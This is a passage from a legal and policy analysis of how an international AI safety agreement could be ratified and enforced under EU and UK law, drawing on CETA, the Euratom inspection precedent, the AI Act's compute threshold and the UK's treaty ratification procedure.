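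Nine member states had still not ratified the EU's trade deal with Canada at the end of November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026). They are Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Carleton University's *Ratification tracker* lists the same nine plus Slovenia for August 2024, so the list seems to have shrunk by one country in more than two years.

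Some of the obstacles had little to do with the disputed investment court. Cyprus's parliament voted against CETA in July 2020, largely because the agreement did not protect the name of halloumi cheese. In a case brought by a Green member of parliament, Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in November 2022 that ratification would be unconstitutional unless the country first changed its Arbitration Act, according to Carleton University. The French National Assembly approved CETA in 2019, but the Senate rejected it in March 2024, and by August 2025 the bill had not returned to the National Assembly. Hungary's new government introduced its bill only after Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election.

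None of these refusals has ended the agreement. The Council of the EU stated in 2016 that provisional application would stop if a member state formally notified it of a "permanent and definitive" failure to ratify. Cyprus never sent such a notice. Even if it did, HillNotes cites an analysis by the European Parliament's research service suggesting that the Council would have to end provisional application by qualified majority. A member state can therefore reject a mixed agreement without formally notifying the Council, in which case most of the agreement continues to apply provisionally.

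The EU does not always press for ratification either. Canada's ambassador to the EU said that Brussels removed a reference to ratifying the Canada trade deal from the joint statement of a summit in Montreal in autumn 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text*, 2026). He still expects several countries to ratify the deal in the next 12 to 18 months.

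Following the precedent of CETA, the EU could probably apply Duties A and B of the example agreement provisionally to commercial developers while national parliaments debated the rest. But the Council left CETA's most contested provisions out of provisional application. If it did the same with military inspections, other governments might wait ten years for the part of an AI agreement they cared about most.

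### Ukraine and Paris

The Netherlands nearly stopped the EU's association agreement with Ukraine. In an advisory referendum in April 2016, 61% of voters opposed it, on a turnout of 32%. All the other member states had ratified it or soon would. That December, the EU's national leaders adopted a decision that the agreement did not commit the EU to admit Ukraine or guarantee its security. The Dutch parliament then approved the agreement, which entered into force in September 2017 with its text unchanged.

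An AI agreement could survive a similar defeat if voters objected to something the text did not require. European leaders could declare, for example, that the agreement gave inspectors no right to see weapons designs. But a declaration could not rescue the agreement if voters disliked its actual duties. One of the thirty parties outside the EU might also dispute the European interpretation.

The EU's agreements with Canada and Ukraine need every member state to ratify because they have only two sides, and the EU side is incomplete until all its members have done so. The Paris climate agreement was easier to bring into force because it needed any 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The EU ratified on 5 October 2016 together with seven of its member states, whose emissions helped the agreement pass the threshold. The agreement entered into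 force a month later. Czechia, the last member state to ratify, did so about a year after the EU.

The missing ratifications did little harm to the Paris Agreement because the EU had promised a single emissions cut for all its members. But if France had not ratified an AI agreement that required inspections, the EU's own ratification would not give inspectors access to a French military laboratory, and no other country's inspectors could make up for the gap.

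### Whether the EU has to wait for its members

The Council often delays concluding a mixed agreement until all the member states are willing to join, a practice called waiting for "common accord". The Court of Justice examined this practice in Opinion 1/19, on the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. The EU had signed the convention in June 2017, but two years later the Council had still not voted on concluding it, and Parliament asked the Court whether the delay was lawful.

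The Council may wait for the member states' common accord before concluding a mixed agreement, but it may not require it, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Press Release No 176/21* (2021). Such a requirement would make the EU's power to conclude the agreement depend on each government's willingness to accept its own part, although the EU treaties provide for a decision by qualified majority. The Court added that a qualified majority can close the debate and adopt the decision at any time. The EU joined the Istanbul Convention in June 2023, for the matters within its powers, although six member states, including Hungary and Bulgaria, had not ratified it.

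For the example agreement, one reluctant government therefore could not legally prevent the EU from accepting the duties on commercial developers, though it could still do so politically if enough other governments preferred to wait with it. The EU's partners might also object, because they would have to admit inspectors to their own military sites while some European ones stayed closed.

Once a mixed agreement is under way, the member states and the EU institutions owe each other "sincere cooperation" under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. In 2005 Sweden, acting on its own, proposed adding PFOS, an industrial chemical, to an annex of a mixed treaty on persistent pollutants, although the EU had decided not to propose it at that stage. The Court held in 2010 that Sweden had broken its duty, because the proposal split the EU's representation and could have led to a rule that bound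 the EU. Under Duty D, a member state that wanted a lower training threshold would likewise have to persuade the rest of the EU before proposing it to the committee.

The same duty limits disputes between member states. In 2006, Ireland lost a case for taking the United Kingdom, then a member, to an international tribunal over a nuclear plant, because much of the dispute concerned EU law. Article 27 of the Framework Convention avoids some of this trouble by having parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules among themselves. A mixed AI agreement would need a similar clause, or German and French regulators might disagree about whether an incident report should follow the agreement or the AI Act.

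The duty of sincere cooperation probably does not require a national parliament to approve the member state's part of an agreement. A government that signed should at least put the agreement to a vote, but the EU treaties set no deadline for this, and several governments have taken years over CETA without being sued.

### The national security reserve

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union add more specific protections. Article 346 allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and to take measures on arms production and trade that it considers necessary to protect those interests. The arms covered are on a 1958 list, which includes military electronics but predates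 modern AI models. Article 347 covers emergencies such as war and serious internal disturbances, when governments must consult one another so that their measures do not disrupt the internal market more than necessary.

A government that relies on Article 346 or 347 has to show why it needs to. In 2018 the Court rejected Austria's argument that protecting secret information required it to give contracts for printing passports and other official documents to one company without a tender. The articles release a government only from duties under EU law, so a member state that had promised inspections to Japan or Canada and then refused them could not use the articles as a defence against those countries.

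The Court set a sharper limit in October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International*. French, Belgian and British courts had asked about laws that made telecommunications companies keep data about their customers' calls and locations, or pass it to intelligence agencies. The Court rejected several governments' argument that EU privacy rules did not apply because the laws' purpose was national security. It held in *La Quadrature du Net* that a security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

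EU privacy rules applied because the laws imposed duties on private companies, and the measures had to be proportionate. The Court of Justice of the EU still left governments considerable room. According to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a state facing a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may order companies to keep everyone's data, if the order lasts no longer than strictly necessary and a court or independent authority can review it.

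### Military AI in existing law

The AI Act excludes AI systems that people put on the market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" narrows this exclusion. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, and so must a military system that someone later uses for civilian work, even temporarily. But an army can use a civilian system for defence without the Act applying to that use.

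This causes a problem for Duty A. Suppose a company trains a large model under a defence contract and begins selling it to banks a year later. The AI Act would apply to the sale, but an agreement that copied the Act's exclusion would not have covered the training run, which is when Duty A requires notice. Negotiators could require notice of every run above the threshold and let governments omit sensitive details, or at least require late notice when a military model moves into civilian use.

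It is also doubtful that the exclusion can be as broad as its wording. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that it arguably conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net* because it covers private companies as well as the state's own activities. This objection is strong for AI systems that process personal data, since EU data protection law may still apply to them. It is weaker against the AI Act itself, because the 2020 judgments concerned privacy rules that already governed what the companies did with data, whereas legislators chose to leave military AI systems out of the AI Act.

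The Framework Convention has similar exclusions for defence and national security. They let the EU avoid the hardest part of the division of powers between it and its member states, but Duty C is designed to remove both.

### Who could admit the inspectors

Only the member state could promise inspectors access to a defence ministry's own data centre. The ministry controls the building and the secrecy rules, and no EU law gives the Commission a right to enter. The reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net* would not help the Commission either, because a member state that kept inspectors out would be refusing access to its own premises, not imposing a duty on a company.

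The EU could more easily promise inspectors access to a commercial data centre that serves only civilian customers. It could do this through an EU regulation, subject to the dispute over competence described earlier. If a national government then ordered the owner to refuse inspectors for security reasons, it would be imposing a duty on a private company in a field that EU law regulates. The Court could ask what the threat was and whether a less drastic measure would be enough. Fear that a foreign inspector might copy a company's training methods would probably not justify the order, because the Court defines national security in terms of threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism.

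Many data centres serve both civilian and military customers, and neither the EU nor the member state alone could promise full access to them. The EU could open the civilian part and the member state could decide about the rest. This works if the army rents its own locked hall, but it works badly if military and civilian jobs run on the same machines at different hours, because an inspector who examined the logs would learn something about both.

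A data centre's customer may also be a foreign government. If the French defence ministry rented servers in Ireland, Ireland would control access to the building, but France would have the secrets to protect. Ireland could not safely promise inspections without asking France. An agreement could require each data centre operator to declare, before any inspection, which governments it serves and which areas are off limits. Governments would then have to claim protection in advance and could not wait until inspectors arrived.

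### Four possible designs

Negotiators could fit the example agreement to these limits in several ways.

| Design | Parties on the European side | Who approves | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-only, with a security exclusion | The EU | Council and Parliament | Civilian sites |
| Mixed agreement | The EU and the member states | Council, Parliament and 27 states | Civilian sites, plus military sites in states that ratify |
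| Two parallel treaties | The EU in one, the member states in the other | The EU for the first, each state for the second | Civilian sites first, military ones later |
| Foreign and security policy agreement | The EU | Council, normally by unanimity | Military sites, if each government cooperates |

An EU-only agreement that excluded military AI would be the fastest to approve, and the EU already accepts a similar exclusion for nuclear material, where Euratom does not inspect defence stocks. The exclusion could grow, however, if the agreement let each government decide what counted as military, because a company with a defence contract would then have an incentive to describe its largest training runs as defence work.

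A single mixed agreement would keep the civilian and military duties in one bargain, while two parallel treaties would let the civilian duties start without waiting for 27 ratifications. The EU split its trade agreement with Singapore in this way after the Court found in 2017 that the EU could not conclude the whole of it alone. The trade part took effect in November 2019, while the investment part waited for the member states to ratify it. Splitting an AI agreement could likewise leave the military treaty unratified for years. The other parties could protect themselves by agreeing that their own military inspections would begin only when named European states, France above all, had ratified that treaty.

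The common foreign and security policy would probably not be a legal basis for this agreement, even though it looks suitable for a security agreement. Parliament has no right to vote or give an opinion on agreements that relate exclusively to that policy. It challenged its exclusion in the Mauritius piracy case, C-658/11. Peers (2014) notes that the agreement with Mauritius also had rules on how that country would try the suspects. The Court nevertheless held that the agreement's main purpose determined the procedure, so Parliament's consent was unnecessary.

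In March 2014, the Council signed and concluded a similar agreement with Tanzania through one decision. In *Parliament v Council C-263/14* (2016), the Court again accepted the foreign policy basis. As in the Mauritius case, it annulled the decision because the Council had not kept Parliament informed, but left the agreement's effects in place. Parliament therefore has a right to be informed even about agreements on which it has no vote.

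The main purpose of the example agreement is to regulate developers, most of them private companies selling to the public, so the Court would be unlikely to accept it as foreign policy. A separate treaty on military laboratories might qualify, but the EU would still have no authority over the laboratories, and a single government could normally veto the decision. A government can also abstain and declare that it will not apply the decision, which lets the others go ahead but keeps its own laboratories closed to outsiders.

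### Legitimacy or vetoes

Supporters of mixed agreements can point out that national parliaments control armies, police and most criminal law. A treaty that sends foreign officials into a defence ministry is easier to justify if the parliament that funds the ministry has voted for it. National debates can also improve an agreement. Wallonia's resistance led Belgium to ask the Court whether CETA's investment court was lawful, which the EU institutions had not asked. Most parliaments do not use their vote to obstruct, as CETA's ratification by 18 member states shows. Hurrelmann (2023) found that governments in Luxembourg and Spain won approval for it with narrow but reliable majorities while the main opposition party abstained.

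Critics reply that voters are already represented twice, by their governments in the Council and by their members in the European Parliament. A mixed agreement also allows one country, or one region of one country, to hold up all the others. Policy Magazine observes that nobody formally coordinates the ratifications and that member states can delay them to exert political pressure. In the halloumi dispute, for example, Cyprus's complaint concerned one product in an agreement covering almost all trade with Canada.

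Whether national approval of an AI agreement is worth the delay should depend on the duty involved. It is worth a long wait for military inspections, because inspectors would not be allowed into military sites without it. It adds much less to a duty on companies to notify the Commission before training a model, which the Council and Parliament could impose by ordinary EU law. The member states' governments may insist on a mixed agreement anyway. In its 2026 decision on the Framework Convention, the Council of the European Union called it "of the utmost importance" that the member states keep a direct role in such negotiations, although it agreed that the EU should join that treaty without them.

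## Making an AI agreement enforceable inside the EU

An agreement that the EU concludes becomes part of EU law when it enters into force, without a separate statute, as in a monist state. Regulators still need specific powers to give orders to a developer. The AI Act already gives them many of these powers, but it is weakest before a model reaches the market, when Duty A of the example agreement applies.

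### When a court will apply the agreement

Under Article 216(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. They also rank above EU legislation, so a directive that breaches one can be invalid, according to the European Court of Justice's summary of the 2008 *Intertanko* judgment. They rank below the EU's founding treaties, which is why the Court could block the passenger data agreement with Canada. If the AI Act conflicted with an AI agreement, the agreement should prevail, though judges would first look for a reading of the Act that avoided the conflict.

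A company or citizen can get a court to enforce this ranking only if the provision they rely on has "direct effect", the EU's usual term for direct application, and often it does not. The basic test comes from the *Demirel* case of 1987. Meryem Demirel, a Turkish citizen who had joined her husband in Germany, challenged an order to leave by citing the European Community's association agreement with Turkey. The Court held that a provision has direct effect if, given the agreement's wording, purpose and nature, it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any further measure. The clauses on free movement of workers only set out a programme for later decisions, so Demirel could not rely on them.

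In *Intertanko*, shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that penalised pollution caused by serious negligence, arguing that it was stricter than two treaties allowed. International Law Observer lists the three conditions the European Court of Justice applied in deciding whether it could review the directive against a treaty: the treaty must bind the EU, its "nature and broad logic" must not rule out such a review, and its provisions must be unconditional and sufficiently precise. The pollution treaty, Marpol, did not bind the EU, which was not a party to it, although all the member states were. The Convention on the Law of the Sea did bind the EU, but the Court found that it gave individuals no rights of their own against states.

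A developer could not use an AI agreement to challenge the AI Act if only the member states had joined it. If the agreement consisted of promises between governments, the Court might also reject the challenge, as it did with one based on the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

A 2004 case about the Étang de Berre, a lagoon near Marseille, is more encouraging. Fishermen sued the French electricity company EDF because its power station was releasing fresh water into the salty lagoon. A protocol on Mediterranean pollution banned such discharges without a permit, and the Court held that the ban had direct effect. Duty A might pass the same test if it barred developers from training a model above the threshold without first notifying a named authority. A campaign group could then rely on it in court, but a regulator would still need legislation setting the size of any fine.

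The rules of the World Trade Organization are an exception, because the Court normally refuses to review EU legislation against them. In 1999 it rejected Portugal's challenge to a Council decision on textile trade with India and Pakistan. WTO rules leave governments room to negotiate over disputes, and the EU's main trading partners did not let their own courts apply them, so reviewing EU legislation against them would have weakened the EU's bargaining position. The Court does so only when an EU measure refers expressly to a WTO provision or when the EU intended the measure to implement a particular WTO obligation.

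The same reasoning could apply to an AI agreement with the United States and China if neither country let developers rely on it in its courts. When the Council concludes an agreement, it can also state that nobody may invoke it directly, as it often does with trade agreements. Such a statement would protect regulators from lawsuits based on the agreement, but it would also prevent a developer from citing the agreement's confidentiality clause against an inspector who copied too much.

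### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This total includes operations used to fine-tune the model and generate synthetic training data, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

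A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. These duties include testing the model for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model and the hardware it runs on from theft.

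*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

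The Commission can fine a developer for intentional or negligent breaches by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Before it is fined, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

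The amendment also gave the AI Office the power to conduct on-site inspections for AI systems, but not for models as such. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the model is the component that generates its answers. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

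AI Office officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to let inspectors in.

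### The problem with a fixed threshold

As training methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The recital on training computation, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time to reflect changes such as better algorithms.

Negotiators could also set the threshold too high from the start if leading models needed less computing power than outsiders assumed. An international agreement with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover a model trained with slightly fewer, even though that model would be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU's threshold could also become too high over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

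The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only once someone can assess what a model can do, which is too late for a notice before training. The annex to the example agreement could therefore use a second trigger, such as a developer's own forecast that a planned model will match the best existing ones. Regulators would also need developers' actual computing figures, which the European Commission says developers must already document for the AI Office.

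### The example agreement under EU law

The Commission can change parts of the AI Act without new legislation. A delegated act changes or supplements non-essential parts of a law, while an implementing act sets uniform details for applying it. The Commission can adopt either only where the law gives it the power to do so.

| Duty | What the AI Act already covers | What the Commission could add itself | What needs new legislation |
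|---|---|---|---|
| A: notice before training | Notice of large models meant for the EU market | A different threshold | Notice of every large run, including research |
| B: incident reports within 72 hours | Reports to the AI Office "without undue delay" | Common reporting rules, in limited cases | A binding deadline and reports to an international body |
| C: international inspections | Model evaluations and EU inspections of some AI systems | Detailed terms of access for evaluators | Entry for foreign inspectors and inspections during training |
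| D: revision of the annex | A power to change the threshold | A threshold that reflects the state of the art | A duty to adopt the committee's figure |
| E: penalties | Fines for breaches of the Act | Procedures for imposing fines | Fines for new duties |

The largest gap in Duty A is research. The Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Yet a developer often knows before training starts that a model will exceed the threshold, and the notification deadline is counted from that moment. The two rules are consistent if the developer must give notice only for a model it intends to release in the EU. A company could then delay its notice for months by saying it had not yet decided whether to release the model there. The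 Commission could not close this gap with a delegated act, because it can use such acts to change thresholds, benchmarks and indicators but not the scope of the Act.

The Act can cover models used only inside a company. If a developer builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the Act normally treats the model as being on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a model with systemic risk. The largest internal models therefore should not be exempt. But the third condition comes from a recital, which guides interpretation without creating duties by itself, and the Commission's later FAQ does not mention it. A model that a company trains in France and uses only in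 California could also fall outside the Act.

For Duty B, "without undue delay" is too vague to guarantee that governments receive a report within 72 hours. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Only the two-day deadline falls within 72 hours. The Commission could set common rules by implementing act if it found the code inadequate, but it has already found it adequate, so amending the Act would be more reliable.

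EU law may also restrict passing those reports abroad. Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality arrangements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI agreement could be such an arrangement, but the article does not mention international organisations, so a report to the agreement's secretariat might not qualify. The July 2026 amendment is stricter, allowing the AI Office to use information obtained through its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission could argue that the agreement overrides both limits because it ranks higher. A developer whose source code leaked abroad would surely contest that, so it would be safer for legislators to expressly permit the sharing.

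For Duty D, the Commission can already change the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. But a committee might lower the threshold for a different reason, such as public alarm after an accident. Lowering the EU threshold would also impose testing and security duties on more companies, in addition to notification. Legislators could avoid this by creating a separate threshold for notification and requiring the Commission to keep it in line with the annex.

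### Inspections and the Euratom precedent

The AI Office's new inspection powers would not be enough for Duty C. They cover AI systems on the market, not models in training, and it is unclear whether they cover data centres that developers only rent. The Commission could try to appoint international inspectors as independent experts to evaluate a model. But these experts work on the Commission's behalf and must keep developers' secrets, so they could not freely report to the agreement's secretariat.

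The EU has admitted international inspectors before, in the nuclear industry. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already had its own inspectors when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1973 Euratom, its seven members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed an agreement to avoid two unrelated inspection systems. The agreement entered into force in 1977 and now covers every EU member state except France.

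Nuclear operators send their accounts of nuclear material to the Commission, which passes the information to the IAEA. The IAEA checks Euratom's findings and can take its own measurements. Since 1992 the two bodies have planned many inspections together and shared equipment, but each draws its own conclusions. If an operator refuses entry to Euratom's inspectors, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days.

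France has separate terms because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state and does not require it to accept IAEA inspections. Its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, in force since 1981, covers only the civilian material that France chooses to submit, and the IAEA selects which of the listed sites to inspect. Euratom inspects civilian nuclear material throughout France, so EU inspectors can see considerably more there than IAEA inspectors can.

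An AI agreement could copy the joint visits by having international inspectors accompany the AI Office. The AI Office would have the right of entry and could call on national police, and a company would face one inspection instead of two. Legislators would first have to extend that right to cover training runs and rented data centres, and allow foreign inspectors to take part. The security exclusion would still keep the AI Office out of military laboratories.

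The comparison has limits. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count material, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything. Euratom also had years of experience before the IAEA began to check its work, whereas the AI Office received its inspection powers only in 2026. France's terms would be a poor model because they rest on a legal distinction between nuclear-weapon states and others, which has no equivalent in AI. If negotiators let one country choose which data centres to open to inspectors, other countries with large AI companies would probably ask for the same.

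### When a member state does not comply

If a member state refused to help inspectors or failed to pass a law that the agreement required, the Commission could start infringement proceedings under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, because the agreement would be part of EU law. The Commission sends the government a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion with a deadline, and finally takes the case to the Court. It took France to the Court over pollution of the Étang de Berre. France argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because the pollution rules belonged to a mixed agreement, but in October 2004 the Court rejected that argument and found France in breach.

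A first judgment normally carries no fine. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring a December 2020 judgment on asylum. The Commission can ask for a fine in the first case only when a government has not reported the laws it passed to carry out a directive. Legislators could use this exception by putting the parts of an AI agreement that require national laws, such as criminal penalties, into a directive.

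The Commission also decides whether to sue, and nobody can force it to. The AI Act's history suggests it may not. Member states were late in setting up the authorities the Act requires, and technical standards were late too. The EU cited both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in the July 2026 amendment. It can change deadlines in its own legislation, but changing one in an international agreement would require the other parties' consent.

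## Approving and implementing an AI agreement in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, powers once held by the monarch that the government now uses in the Crown's name. Parliament can object before ratification, but the government does not need its approval. Parliament has more influence over implementation, because a treaty has no effect in domestic law without legislation. An AI agreement could clear Parliament in under two months, but the UK would still need legislation to require developers to report their training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

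### The 21-day procedure

From 1924, governments generally laid treaties before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying them. This custom was known as the Ponsonby rule, after Arthur Ponsonby, the minister who announced it. The government could go ahead unless Parliament objected, according to the Hansard Society, a research charity. In 1915, however, Ponsonby had argued for Parliament's "express consent" to every treaty. Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* made the custom law.

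Under the Act, a minister lays the treaty before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum and publishes the text. The government must then wait 21 sitting days, counting only days on which both Houses sit. If neither House votes against ratification in that time, the government may ratify. Neither House has to hold a debate or a vote.

If the House of Commons, the elected chamber, votes against ratifying a treaty, a minister who still wants to ratify it must lay a statement before Parliament explaining why. The Commons then has another 21 sitting days in which it can vote against ratification again. The Act sets no limit on how many times this can be repeated, so the Commons could delay a treaty indefinitely, but only by voting against it in every period. If only the unelected House of Lords votes against ratification, the minister can lay a statement and ratify without a further wait.

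Ministers can extend the first period by up to 21 sitting days at a time. A minister who believes that a treaty should "exceptionally" be ratified without the procedure can also skip it, unless either House has already voted against ratification. The minister must then lay the treaty and their reasons before Parliament as soon as practicable. The Act does not define an exceptional case. A government might use this route after a serious AI accident, if other countries wanted an inspection agreement in force within days.

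Recesses can extend the 21-day period considerably. Suppose a minister laid and published the example agreement on Thursday 1 July 2027, and both Houses sat from Monday to Thursday. The recess dates in this table are invented but follow a typical pattern.

| Dates in 2027 | Parliament | Sitting days counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Minister lays the agreement | 0 |
| 5–22 July | Sits for three weeks | 12 |
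| 23 July–5 September | Summer recess | 12 |
| 6–16 September | Sits for two weeks | 20 |
| 17 September–10 October | Recess for party conferences | 20 |
| 11 October | Sits; the period ends | 21 |

The period would end 102 days after the minister laid the agreement, compared with 39 days without a recess. If the minister had laid it one week earlier, the period would have ended on 13 September, four weeks sooner.

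### The Act's record

Parliament has never blocked a treaty under the Act. The Commons has not voted against one, according to BFPG's *Government Foreign Policy Must Reckon with an Increasingly Muscular Parliament*, and PoliticsHome reports only one vote against, by the Lords. That vote concerned a treaty the government signed with Rwanda in December 2023 so that it could send asylum seekers there. On 22 January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that ministers should not ratify it until the promised protections were in place. The government ratified it in April anyway, but a new government abandoned the scheme in July after a general election.

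The Lords' International Agreements Committee reviewed how the Act had worked during the committee's first years of scrutinising treaties and found it seriously inadequate. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), the committee's outgoing chair, Lord Goldsmith, said that 21 days did not allow a proper review of an important treaty. The committee had just over three weeks to report on the agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. Another member said that the committee had once sent the House a report without having been able to take evidence.

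The government gives the committee more time to examine free trade agreements. As a concession, it provides the signed text before the 21 days begin, which usually allows three to four months for an inquiry. The concession covers only treaties that the government formally classes as free trade agreements, so an AI agreement would not qualify, however important it was.

Goldsmith also described the Commons' power to delay ratification as "more theoretical than real". The government controls most of the Commons' time, and MPs cannot vote without a debate. When the Conservative opposition asked for a debate on the Chagos treaty, the government refused. Lord Callanan, a Conservative, pointed out that Ponsonby had promised in 1924 to find time for a debate whenever an opposition party formally asked for one.

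The minister, Baroness Chapman, did not know why the Commons had not held the debate. She promised the committee earlier notice of treaties and fuller explanatory memoranda, and said the government would consider requests for more time case by case. But she ruled out changing the Act, arguing that a compulsory vote would make it harder to negotiate. She also noted that Canada's parliament gets the same amount of time and that the parliaments of Australia and New Zealand get less.

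The UK looks unusual by another comparison, as PoliticsHome reports evidence to the committee that 148 countries require parliamentary approval for some or all treaties. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary scrutiny of treaties* (2025) supports a consent vote for the most significant agreements. CITP, a trade policy research centre, describes a version of this vote in which committees in both Houses would first identify the treaties that deserve close attention. A treaty admitting foreign inspectors to British laboratories would surely be among them.

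### Memoranda

The Act covers only agreements that bind the UK under international law and require ratification. Governments can avoid it by signing a memorandum of understanding, as the UK has done repeatedly on AI. In April 2024 it signed one with the United States on testing advanced models together. The two countries signed another in September 2025, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States paused it three months later in a trade dispute, and because the text was not binding, the UK had no treaty claim.

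The UK signed further memoranda in 2025 with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. These could not be treaties, because companies are not states.

Chapman told the Lords that memoranda contain nothing particularly contentious, and that she did not know how many she had signed. Her first point is hard to accept as a general rule, because the original plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was in a memorandum, which the government only later replaced with a treaty.

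Informal arrangements on AI can lapse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests new models before their release because developers let it. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but those talks would not have been needed if the government had a legal right to the models.

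The UK's largest current AI initiative may also fall outside the Act. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November summit. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. If the leaders adopt it as a declaration, as they do with most G20 texts, ministers will not have to lay it before Parliament.

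### Why a treaty needs an act

The leading case on dualism in the UK arose from the collapse of the International Tin Council, a London-based organisation that bought and sold tin to stabilise its price. The Council ran out of money in October 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued its member governments, including the UK's, arguing they were liable for its debts. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected the claims. It held that British courts cannot enforce rights or duties created by a treaty unless Parliament has put them into domestic law.

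The treaty can still influence how judges read a statute. If an act is ambiguous, courts presume that Parliament meant to comply with the UK's international obligations. This presumption could help a regulator that already had the power to inspect AI companies, but it could not create that power.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in the *Miller* case of January 2017. By eight votes to three, it held that ministers could not start the UK's withdrawal from the EU without an act of Parliament, because withdrawal would remove rights Parliament had made part of domestic law. The majority said that ministers can make and end treaties freely only because doing so does not change domestic law. Ministers could therefore commit the UK to the example agreement on their own authority, but they could not rely on the agreement to send an inspector into a private data centre. If Parliament later passed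 an AI act, ministers might need its permission to leave the agreement, at least if leaving would remove rights the act had created.

UK governments normally have the necessary legislation in place before they ratify a treaty, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The government is following the same order with a convention to set up a commission on compensation claims for Ukraine. In *International Claims Commission*, the Foreign Office minister Doughty (2026) said that he had signed the convention in December 2025, that the government would lay it before Parliament, and that ratification would require "further domestic steps".

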